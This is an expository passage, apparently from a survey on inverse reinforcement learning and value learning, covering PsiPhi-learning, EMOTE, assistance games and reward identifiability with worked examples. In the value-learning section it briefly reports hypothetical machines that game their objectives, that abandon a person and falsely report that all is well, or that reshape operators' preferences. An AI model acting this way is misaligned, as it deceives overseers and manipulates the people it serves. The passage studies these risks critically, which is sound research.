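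IRL can still be useful when the observed agent reacts to the observer, because a learned reward can predict the reaction. In Swamy and colleagues' merging scenario, it did so before the robot had seen any such reaction. But the observer must then also make an assumption about what people know of its plans. Swamy and colleagues' reward-based robot assumes that the human has access to its future plan, which they admit amounts to assuming that people can read its mind. A car that blocks two lanes to move somebody into a third is also plainly intervening in that person's driving, even though it worked out how to do so effectively from recordings that disturbed nobody.

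Reactions can also spoil the data. For example, the robot that always waited never learned that the human would yield. Similarly, a navigation app that sends thousands of people down a pleasant road makes it less pleasant. Tran and colleagues therefore ask for a model of the traffic as a whole, in addition to any model of individual travellers, wherever travellers affect one another through congestion. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* notes that people's driving depends partly on how aggressively the cars around them behave. Preferences inferred from today's roads may therefore be a poor guide to roads with many robots.

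### The observer's own performance

PsiPhi-learning (ΨΦ-learning) comes closest to testing whether an observer can model other agents without doing worse at its own task. Filos and colleagues give the observer its own task and reward. It shares an environment with other agents and sees what they do, but it isn't told what they want, and they have no reason to teach it.

The method uses successor features, a framework that Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017 for reusing what an agent has learned in one task when it takes on another. For each observed agent, it estimates Ψ(s,a), the discounted amount of each feature that will accumulate if the observer takes action a in state s and then behaves as that agent would. It also estimates the agent's preferences as a list of weights, w, so that the value of the action to the agent is Ψ(s,a)·w. Because all the agents share the same features and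 differ only in their weights, the observer can combine another agent's Ψ with its own weights to estimate how well that agent's behaviour would serve the observer's purposes.

Suppose that overtaking and then driving as one driver does leads to 10 units of progress and 4 of closeness to other cars, while staying in lane and then driving as another driver does leads to 6 and 1. An observer that values progress at 1 and closeness at −2 scores overtaking at 10 − 8 = 2 and staying at 6 − 2 = 4, so it stays in lane. If it valued closeness at −0.5 instead, the scores would be 8 and 5.5, and it would overtake. The observer makes this comparison at every step and includes its own policy among the candidates. If the other drivers' behaviour isn't useful to it, its own policy should score highest, and it learns by trial and error as if it were alone.

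The experiments tested ΨΦ-learning on three versions of a simulated motorway, with three runs of each. When the other cars had the same goal as the observer, pure imitation learned fastest, but ΨΦ-learning was competitive and beat an ordinary learner that ignored the other cars. In a version meant to mislead, the other cars stood still while the observer had to accelerate and reach a particular lane. Imitation failed badly, and ΨΦ-learning did about as well as the ordinary learner. In the most realistic version, the other cars varied in preferred speed, lane and following distance, and ΨΦ-learning clearly outperformed every other method. In a separate test with coloured coins, the observer watched agents that collected only red or only green coins. It then had to do tasks such as collecting red coins while avoiding green ones. It reached the maximum score after one practice episode, while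 a leading imitation method needed 100.

This is real evidence that modelling others need not hurt the observer and can help it a good deal. The standing cars matter most, because the danger for an observer is that it will pick up habits that don't suit its task. Filos and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the observer can fall short of the best possible behaviour when it begins a new task:

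shortfall ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ × distance to the nearest observed preferences + error terms)

where φ is a bound on the size of the features and the error terms measure how badly the observer has estimated the features and their future totals. With γ = 0.9 the fraction at the front is 20, so the guarantee is worth little unless one of the observed agents wants nearly the same thing as the observer and the estimates are good.

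The experiments leave out the mutual reasoning that makes a merge difficult. The other cars followed fixed scripts, so they might brake when the observer pulled out, but they wouldn't bluff. The paper also excludes settings in which each agent has to reason about what the others expect of it.

Modelling other agents from recordings doesn't disturb what they are doing. Such observation is enough for prediction if the conditions of interest already occur in the data and, where people care about one another, if the observer can see the same people with different companions. The claim that modelling others doesn't harm the observer's own performance is supported only by simulations, where it holds when the observer can fall back on its own experience and nobody behaves strategically. It can also hold when others react, provided that the observer's model predicts their reactions roughly correctly,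 but then the observer disturbs their task. In Swamy and colleagues' version of the merge, the robot earned the most reward by pulling in front of the human and making them slow down.

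## From predicting an agent to serving it: value learning

A robot that pulls in front of a driver to make them slow down has predicted the driver well, but it hasn't done them a favour. It used the driver's preferences to get what it wanted for itself. Value learning is the proposal to build machines that learn what people value and act on that, instead of pursuing an objective that a programmer fixed in advance. Its supporters argue from three premises:

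1. Any objective that people write down will leave out things they care about.
2. What people do is evidence of what they care about.
3. A machine that is unsure what people want will keep learning, and will let them correct it.

### The case for learning values

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) defends the first premise with the example of a machine told to find a cure for cancer that doesn't harm the patient. These instructions don't rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people for experiments or filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories. The paper also discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine to bring about as much of it as possible. The machine would score highest by making vast numbers of cheap mechanical dolls with happy faces. If the programmers banned dolls, it could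 drug people, and if they banned drugs, it could stimulate people's brains directly. Each ban would block one route but leave the machine maximising the wrong thing, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged.

Soares describes a similar case on a small scale. In a 2002 experiment, an algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, which nobody had thought to exclude. The premise is weaker for closed problems such as chess.

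Earlier sections gave evidence for the second premise, at least for taxi drivers and commuters. Stuart Russell built all three premises into a design in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Under the design's three principles, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. In an earlier article for *Scientific American*, Russell wrote "values" where the book has "preferences", and specified that the machine should have no other built-in aim, not even self-preservation.

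The uncertainty is meant to make the machine safer. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) illustrates this with a case from Russell's group, which studies such situations as "assistance games" between a person and a machine. Robbie, a robot, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and that not booking is worth 0. If those are the only two options, Robbie books the room, just as it would if it knew the value was exactly 10.

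If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that Harriet wants the room, and in those cases it is worth 30 to her on average. The expected value if Robbie asks her first is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is higher than if he books without asking. Russell points out more generally that a machine can replace uncertainty with an average if it will never learn any more, so it has a reason to consult someone only if it might get further evidence.

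That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If Robbie put the value between 0 and 20, asking would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking. Even in the original case, asking is worthwhile only if the bother to Harriet amounts to less than 8 and she knows what she wants. The third premise therefore holds for a machine that is still uncertain and expects people's answers to be informative, but a machine that is confident and wrong has no such reason to ask.

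### One inference, several uses

Suppose Harriet's past bookings show that she will pay up to £60 extra a night for a quiet room. A program that only forecasts demand will predict that she takes one at £40 extra and refuses at £80. A machine that adopts her goal as its own will look for quiet for itself. This is no use in a hotel, but an engineer would want a self-driving car to adopt the goals of the careful driver it learned from. A machine that acts for Harriet's benefit will try to get her a quiet room.

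Knowing the £60 figure is just as useful to parties that don't have Harriet's interests at heart. Another guest's software, bidding against her for the last quiet room, can win it with £61. The hotel can charge her £59, and a dishonest hotel can invent a wedding party on the floor below to sell her the upgrade. All of them benefit from an accurate model of Harriet, just as the robot trying to get past the patrollers benefited from an accurate model of them.

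Knowing a preference doesn't create a motive to respect it. Soares notes that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. An intelligent machine could likewise understand what its makers meant and have no inclination to do it. In Russell's design the motive comes from the first principle, which the engineers have to build in because the machine can't learn it by watching people.

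Even with that motive, a machine might satisfy people in the wrong way. Soares treats inverse reinforcement learning as one approach to a machine that does what its operator means, and warns of two ways such a machine could go wrong. In the first, the operator's friend has to go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend what it saved on improving the operator's life. The second outcome may look better from what the operator can see. The machine could also change the operator to make their preferences easier to satisfy. Its designers can't simply forbid it to influence people, since every question it asks influences them a little. Russell believes something like this already happens on social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable.

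### Adding another agent's reward to one's own

One way to give a machine a stake in somebody else's preferences is to add their inferred reward to its own:

R′ = λR + (1 − λ)R̂

Here R is the machine's own reward, R̂ is the reward it has inferred for the other agent, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The sum makes sense only if the two rewards are on comparable scales, and behaviour is little help with that because it doesn't reveal the overall size of an agent's rewards. If the inferred R̂ is too large, it will dominate the sum.

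In 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, in *EMOTE*, tried to solve this by measuring the other agent's rewards against the observer's own. Their agents move around a grid, and each collects pellets of its own colour. The observer learns by trial and error how much each action is worth to it, its own Q. It then interprets another agent as follows:

1. It records the situation the other agent is in and the action that agent takes.
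2. A neural network alters the situation as little as it can until the observer itself would choose that action there. The other agent's pellets, for example, usually change to the observer's colour.
3. The observer looks up its own Q for the action in the altered situation and assumes that the action is worth the same to the other agent.
4. It works back to the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation: R̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − γ max Q̂(s′,a′).

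Suppose the observer values stepping on the recoloured pellet at 14.5, and the best continuation from the next state at 5. With γ = 0.9, the inferred reward is 14.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 10. If the observer's own pellets are also worth 10 to it, the two rewards are on the same scale.

Senadeera and colleagues present the uniqueness of the inferred reward as an advantage, but it comes from assuming that the two agents are "analogous", meaning that for everything one values, the other values something about as much. One person's liking for chocolate can then stand in for another's liking for liquorice. If the other agent cared ten times as much about everything, EMOTE would still infer a reward of about 10. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when the other agent has more complex goals than the observer, or goals with no counterpart, as when one agent collects things and the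 other explores.

They compared EMOTE with a selfish agent that ignored other agents. The figures below are for the version of EMOTE that alters the situation one feature at a time. Another version, which redraws the whole picture, gave broadly similar results. The observer's main goal in every game is to collect all its pellets.

| Game | Selfish agent's win rate | EMOTE's win rate | Effect on the other agents |
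|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents collect pellets | 95% | 93% | Observer takes 1.88 and 1.25 of their pellets, down from 2.38 and 1.66 |
| Other agent is locked in | 80% | 93% | Observer opens the door 99% of the time, up from 44% |
| One of the other agent's pellets is locked in | 89% | 94% | Observer opens the door 40% of the time, up from 9% |
| The agents can harm each other | 46% | 40% | Observer harms the other 24% of the time, down from 50% |
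| The other agent wants only to harm the observer | 73% | 44% | Observer harms the other 10% of the time, down from 29% |

Consideration for others lowered the observer's win rate little or not at all when the agents were not enemies. The win rate was higher in the two games with a locked door, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the reported margins of error overlap. However, the considerate observer won far less often against an opponent whose only aim was to harm it. Part of this drop depends on how well the observer infers the other agent's reward. An earlier method with the same aim, which inferred rewards differently, had win rates of only 26% and 31% in the two hostile games.

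The other agents followed fixed policies, so none could learn to take advantage of the observer's consideration. The researchers also chose to make the observer considerate. If they had put a minus sign in front of R̂, the same inference would have helped it harm the other agent more effectively.

### How much a machine has to learn

In a sequence of posts that began in 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes two aims for value learning. *What is narrow value learning?* describes a machine that behaves as people want in a particular domain, with no expectation that it will do so in unfamiliar circumstances. Simple imitation qualifies, and Shah places most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in this category. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a machine that learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function, a rule that scores whole histories of events,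 covering what people care about in general. By maximising this function, the machine could make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. There are many degrees in between, from the very narrow task of learning which foods somebody likes to the much more general one of learning their life goals and helping to achieve them.

The two aims require very different levels of accuracy in the learned reward function. Suppose every hotel Harriet has stayed in had working fire alarms. Her bookings then reveal nothing about how much she values them, and a booking assistant might give them no weight at all. This omission is harmless as long as the assistant chooses among similar hotels, and a slightly wrong weight on price will at worst cost her a few pounds. But if a machine with the same reward function designed a new hotel for her, it would leave out the alarms to save money.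 Soares quotes Russell's explanation that an optimiser will often set variables missing from its objective "to extreme values".

Accurate prediction does not protect against this. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post that Shah included in the sequence, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that says the person enjoys boring tasks will be right about 99% of their actions. The model works very well for predicting what they will do tomorrow, but a machine that used it to please them would give them more of these tasks.

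An ambitious value learner would also need the right answer in situations nobody has faced, where, as Shah notes, people haven't yet worked out what they would count as good. People care about far more than their actions can show, a wider difficulty that de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others. If it knows that someone wants to stay healthy, for instance, it can infer a good deal about how they would value a food they have never come across.

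Shah warns that small errors in a specification can have bad results, but in the discussion below his post he says that missing the exact target might leave the outcome only very slightly worse than the best possible. Both can be true because errors differ in kind. Weighing price against quiet slightly wrongly does little damage, whereas leaving out fire safety could be fatal. Ambitious value learning can tolerate errors of the first kind, but it needs some way to discover considerations that the specification leaves out.

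### Several values in place of one reward

Even an accurate reward function does little to explain why a person prefers one thing to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much each agent cares about it. The method starts with a list of values that matter in the domain. For each value, it learns a "grounding", a reward function that measures how well an action serves that value. It also learns each agent's "value system", a set of weights, and the agent's overall reward is the weighted sum of the groundings. The algorithms adapt IRL and learning from comparisons between trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate them in a simulated firefighting scenario and on route choices in a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

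Two commuters, Ana and Ben, care about speed and low emissions. A bridge road scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for low emissions, and a valley road scores 0.5 and 0.8. Ana gives speed a weight of 0.8 and low emissions 0.2, so the bridge road is worth 0.76 to her and the valley road 0.56. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the roads are worth 0.41 and 0.71 to him. Two separate reward functions could record that Ana takes the bridge road and Ben the valley road, but scoring each value separately also shows that they disagree about how much speed matters relative to low emissions. If a new road scores 0.7 and 0.6, it will be worth 0.68 to Ana and 0.63 to Ben. That makes it the second choice of both, and an obvious compromise if they have to share a taxi.

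The PsiPhi-learning method in the previous section also gave agents common features and individual weights. Here the features correspond to named values, which people can inspect and dispute. Someone still has to choose the list of values, and behaviour may not reveal the weights. In the road example, correlations between values made the weights harder to infer. If the cleanest route is nearly always also the quickest, a commuter's choices can't show which of the two the commuter cares about.

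### Whether preferences are the right target

A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this. It gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two without regarding them as equally good. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 on one side would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. A reward function has to rank the options or call them equal, so a machine that maximises it may steer the person towards a choice they haven't made. The paper cites experiments in which people had gaps of this kind in their preferences.

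Their more basic objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so working out how a preference extends to a new case requires knowing the reasons behind it. Preferences also change, and sometimes the new ones are no better informed than the old. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with the machine, so measuring how well it satisfies them can't distinguish a machine that respects people from one that has shaped what they want. *Position* (2026) objects even to preferences that are coherent and widely accepted, arguing that they often lead societies into dysfunction.

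Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each machine follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant, for example, wouldn't pretend to know the answer to the emigrant's dilemma, and might refuse to help an angry user hurt someone. They point out that people who rate chatbots' answers already apply such standards, because they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than which one they personally prefer.

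The best reply to these critics starts from their acceptance of reward learning for buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They also say a good assistant must still learn the preferences of the person it assists. On this view, an inferred reward is still useful evidence about how to help, but maximising it is no longer the whole objective.

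Russell has a partial answer to the problem of changing preferences. According to Quanta Magazine, he suggests that machines could learn "meta-preferences", or people's views on which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Someone might welcome a good teacher's influence but resent an advertisement's. Learning these views would help prevent manipulation, although meta-preferences can change too. Russell also expects that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight, but they would need a standard for what counts as harmful. On this point, the critics seem right that preferences alone are not enough.

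The objection is most serious for ambitious value learning. Some people say that humans have no true utility function. Shah replies that one could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions and choose a function that makes the best one optimal. This works only if such a ranking exists, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny for the hardest choices. Shah's thought experiment also lets the machine observe people in simulated lives with false memories. A reader objected that someone who had lived a different life would have different values. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed. A hotel booking raises neither problem if Harriet has a settled view of how much quiet is worth to her.

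## Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with enough recordings to know Harriet's whole policy, an observer can't work out her reward function, because other reward functions would have led her to do the same things. This is true even if her preferences are settled, a reward function can express them, and the observer's behavioural model describes exactly how she chooses. Researchers call this problem reward ambiguity, or partial identifiability, and it is separate from the ambiguity that comes from irrationality. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart under each of the usual behavioural models, and when the difference matters.

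### Rewards of zero and rewards of any size

The all-zero reward fits any agent that the observer assumes to be optimal, but under Boltzmann rationality it implies that the agent chooses at random. The commuter from the first section took route A on eight days out of ten. An indifferent commuter would take it on exactly eight days with probability 4.4%, compared with 30% under the fitted weights. After thirty days in the same proportions, the likelihood ratio against indifference would be more than 300 to 1.

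If an agent always acts optimally, what an observer can infer about its preferences depends on how it breaks ties. If an indifferent agent eventually takes every equally good action, then one that always takes action A must prefer A to the alternatives. Skalse and Abate proved that under any other tie-breaking rule, the observer can't always recover even the full set of optimal policies.

The observer still can't separate the size of the rewards from β. The commuter's behaviour implies that A beats B by 1.39 units if β is 1, by 0.28 if β is 5, and by 13.9 if β is 0.1. The observer can still predict the commuter's choices, on these roads or others, as long as it keeps using the β it assumed, but it can't compare how much different people care. Two commuters may both take A on eight days in ten, although one cares ten times as much as the other and chooses less reliably, with a β one tenth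 as large. A council deciding whose road to repair first could not tell from their trips which of them stands to lose more.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of alternatives comes from potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), chosen in any way at all, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the reward may now also depend on the next state, s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) for arriving somewhere and loses Φ(s) for leaving where it was. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

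[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the second bracket's other term cancels a term in the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. The agent is already in s₀, so every course of action loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

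An agent's mistakes don't reveal whether its reward has been shaped either. Shaping lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in Q between actions. Kang gives a short proof that the same holds for the "soft" Q of maximum-entropy models.

Suppose someone walks from home to the office and can stop at a café on the way. Let γ be 0.9, and set Φ to 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward adds 9 for entering the café and subtracts 10 for leaving one step later. Valued from home, that 10 is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. If the walker stays, each further step in the café subtracts 1, and an endless stay subtracts a discounted total of 9, which also cancels the reward for entering. A person who is indifferent to the café therefore behaves exactly like one who loves arriving and hates leaving.

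With 100 states and four actions, a reward function that depends on state and action has 400 numbers. A policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 are the values of Φ, one for each state. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in economics, and Haoyang Cao and colleagues in IRL, with proving that nothing else is missing in this case, provided the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

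One reward in the family always fits the behaviour without explaining it. It gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, which for the commuter is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. The difference is 1.39, as it should be, and a reward defined this way fits any agent that gives every action some chance. Under this reward, a driver who usually turns on to a slow ramp does so because they like the ramp itself, and the motorway beyond it has no effect on the choice.

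Economists supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action in every state. The other rewards then follow from the policy. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues (2026), in a study of readers of serialised fiction, set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows the observer to fix the average reward over several actions instead. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but with the wrong rewards, so a good fit cannot confirm the assumption.

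### What the commuter thinks of tolls

The route example contains a simpler ambiguity. The earlier fit gave the commuter a weight of −0.69 on every ten minutes of travel and +0.69 on every toll. A driver with these weights would choose a toll road over a free road of equal length two times in three. Hardly anybody would pay a toll that saves no time, so the weights are almost certainly wrong.

The commuter only ever chose between two routes. Compared with B, route A saves ten minutes and costs one toll, so the data determine only the combined effect of the two:

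weight on tolls − weight on time = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

One equation cannot settle two weights. All four drivers in this table would take A on eight days in ten.

| Weight on time | Weight on tolls | Chance of taking a toll road over a free road of equal length | Share of trips on a new, free road of 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | +0.69 | 67% | 22% |
| −1.39 | 0 | 50% | 29% |
| −2.08 | −0.69 | 33% | 36% |
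| −3.00 | −1.61 | 17% | 47% |

The fit produced the weights in the first row because it started with both at zero. Each step moved them by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it stopped at the nearest pair that satisfied the equation. If it had started with −2 on time and zero on tolls, it would have ended at −1.69 and −0.31, which fit the ten days of data equally well but imply that the commuter dislikes tolls.

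The observer never saw a third route that could separate the effect of time from that of tolls. The free 25-minute road would do this because it differs from B only in time. If the commuter took it 2.8 times as often as B, the weight on time would have to be −2.08, and the equation would then give a weight on tolls of −0.69. Without that evidence, an observer that assumes nobody enjoys paying can still discard the first row, but it will know very little about how many drivers the new road would attract.

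### Where the ambiguity is harmless

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and Abate proved that, for agents that follow the Boltzmann rule or its causal-entropy version, every reward function that fits the agent's policy ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward function does. A machine that maximises any of these rewards, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, will therefore choose a policy that is best by the agent's own standards. For maximum-entropy models, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the rewards that fit also agree on how much better one policy is than another, so even the reward made of logarithms can be used for such comparisons.

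A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its preferences. Someone who chooses A every day shows that they like A at least as much as B and C, but not which of those two they prefer. An observer can reproduce this person's behaviour perfectly and still not know where they will go when A closes. According to Skalse and Abate, this ambiguity exists in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

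### Where it stops being harmless

Potential shaping, in the form given above, leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if actions start to lead to different states, because its terms cancel along any trajectory. Skalse and Abate identify another ambiguity that does not have this property. An agent that is unsure where an action will lead chooses by the average reward over the possible next states, so the observer can move reward between those states without changing the behaviour, as long as the average stays the same.

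Their example is a grid with slippery ground. An agent that tries to go right ends up one square to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work in the same way. The edges wrap around, so the agent never hits a wall. These two reward functions, with numbers filled in for illustration, fit the same behaviour there:

| Movement that results | R₁ | R₂ |
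|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both R₁ and R₂, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0. If the ground dries, so that the agent always lands where it aims, an agent with R₁ still goes right, but an agent with R₂ goes left. The observer could not have told the two agents apart on slippery ground, however long it watched.

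Even when rewards are written as R(s,a), without the next state, two rewards that predict the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, as Rawat and Rust point out. This is because shaping then adds γ times the average of Φ over the next states, and that average depends on the old transition probabilities.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. In the café example, the walker does not care about the café, but the 9 gained for arriving and the 10 lost for leaving cancel only if γ is 0.9. A machine that planned with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the visit at 9 − 8 = +1 and might make a detour for it. At 0.95, it would value the visit at 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 and would avoid the café.

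Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions can fit the same policy in one environment but be as far apart as their distance measure allows in another with different transition probabilities. Such a pair exists for every policy and every change in the transition probabilities, even a slight change in a single state. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions make no difference to where it ends up.

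These are worst cases, and they include some very odd motives, such as R₂, which few people would propose as an account of what anybody wants. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer with a preference for simple rewards could do better when true rewards tend to be simple, though they leave the details to later work. That preference would rule out R₂, but it would help less with tolls, where the four pairs of weights are about equally simple and give results for the new road that differ by a factor of two.

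### Watching the same agent somewhere else

A reward function that fits by accident in one environment will usually fail in another. The driver on the slow ramp may like ramps or may want the motorway it leads to. If roadworks divert the ramp back into town, a driver who wants the motorway will stop using the ramp.

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2021, which Rawat and Rust report. If an observer sees the agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, it can determine the reward up to a constant. The reason is that an alternative reward has to pass as a shaped version of the true one in both places. That requires potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ for which

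γP₁Φ₁ − Φ₁ = γP₂Φ₂ − Φ₂

in every state and for every action, where P₁ and P₂ take the average over next states in each environment. When the environments are sufficiently different, only constant potentials satisfy all of these equations. In the example with 100 states and four actions, two policies supply 600 numbers for 400 unknowns. The constant that remains is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward at every step changes no decision.

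Rawat and Rust mention later results that extend this idea. Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a condition under which rewards learned in several environments transfer to new environments, even though the observer hasn't fully determined those rewards. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different horizons can reveal the discount factor as well as the reward.

Rawat and Rust call the ability to run such experiments a luxury, and the need for them weakens the case for learning from recordings alone. The variation sometimes arises without an experiment, as when a bridge closes or a new road opens. When it doesn't, as with the Danish car tax, more data of the same kind will not help. The theorem also assumes that the agent wants the same things in both environments. A person who drives to work on weekdays and to the beach on Sundays acts in two environments,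 but may have a different reward function in each.

Some predictions about new situations need less evidence. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who found important classes of counterfactual predictions that hold even though the rewards remain ambiguous. Kalouptsidi and colleagues saw this as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

If an agent follows the Boltzmann rule, candidate rewards that differ only by shaping give the same predictions after two kinds of change. When a road closes and all the others still lead where they did, the shaping terms cancel on the remaining routes as before, so each of these candidates predicts the same diversion. The candidates also give the same prediction when one road gets a new charge, because the charge is added to each of them in the same way. To make this second prediction, however, the observer has to know how much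 the charge matters to the driver in units of reward, which it doesn't know in the toll example.

### Agents that are still learning

Everything so far assumes that the observed agent already knows what it likes and how to get it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their example is a viewer who tries films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, while a recommendation system tries to work out their taste. The system sees which films the viewer chose, but not how good the viewer found them.

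The paper has two models of such a viewer. In the first, the viewer is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total reward they would have had by always choosing the best option, minus the total they actually had. It may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices, so the average regret per choice falls towards zero. A viewer who loses one unit of reward on each of the first 20 evenings and nothing afterwards has an average regret of 0.2 after 100 evenings and 0.02 after 1,000. The model assumes nothing else about how the viewer learns.

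In the second, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, applied to their current estimate of each option's reward. The estimates improve over time. The sum of their errors up to time T grows no faster than T to some power below 1, so the average error approaches zero, but the viewer keeps making the mistakes that come from β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then ask whether the observer's own average error can also fall to zero for three increasingly difficult goals. The answers are the same whether the agent faces the same choice repeatedly or moves between states.

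| What the observer tries to learn | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the reward implies | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action, up to a constant | Impossible | Possible |

The positive result for no-regret learners has a short proof. At each step, the observer assumes that only the learner's previous action earns any reward. Acting on the observer's predictions then means copying the learner's choices one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from doing this exceeds the learner's by at most 1, or by at most 1 per state when there are several states.

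A simple example proves that watching an agent for longer may not reveal its rewards. An agent that always takes the first of two actions may value both equally, with rewards (0.5, 0.5), or only the first, with rewards (1, 0). In both cases its regret is zero and its behaviour is the same. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 steps, the observer's errors will add up to at least 350 in one of the two cases, and longer observation doesn't reduce the average error.

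An observer can infer more from a Boltzmann learner because it takes every action occasionally, and takes actions it values less more rarely. The observer estimates the rewards by counting how often each action has occurred, taking logarithms, dividing by β and shifting the results so that they sum to a chosen total. For the commuter, with β = 1 and a total of zero, this gives +0.69 for A and −0.69 for B. Early choices, made when the learner's estimates were poor, distort the counts, but their influence fades. If the learner's summed errors grow like √T, the observer's grow only slightly faster.

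This guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action, which may take a long time if there are many. It is also weaker when some actions are rare, because the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. The bound is ten times looser when that probability is 1% than when it is 10%.

The two conjectures concern specific bounds, but part of what they would establish already follows from the proven result. If every estimated reward is within ε of the true reward, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most 2ε worse than the best action. So for a single repeated choice, an observer that learns the values will also learn the best action, subject to the same two limitations.

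Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that knowing the best action may not be very useful, since a reward function should also lead to good behaviour in a different environment. They also doubt that people are Boltzmann learners, because following the rule perfectly would require perfect estimates of what every action is worth. And the rule helps an observer only if the agent makes mistakes often enough. With β = 1, the commuter takes the slow road on two days in ten. If the rewards stayed the same and β were 5, the odds against that choice would be 1,024 to 1, and the observer would wait nearly three years, on average, to see it once.

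## Why observation alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

A chess player leaves the queen where a bishop can take it and loses the game. The move may have been a blunder, or the player may be a parent who wanted their child to win. In earlier sections, the observer had a behavioural model of how a person's wishes turn into actions. Without one, the observer must use the same moves to infer both what the player wants and how well they play.

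If the observer knew one of these, it could infer a good deal about the other. Rawat and Rust mention a study of tennis that assumes the server wants to win, which makes it possible to infer the server's beliefs from their choices. An observer that knew the chess player wanted to win could likewise conclude that they hadn't noticed the bishop. If it knew instead that the player never overlooks a bishop, it would conclude that they meant to lose the queen.

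### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (republished on the Alignment Forum in 2018), Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem "remains wide open".

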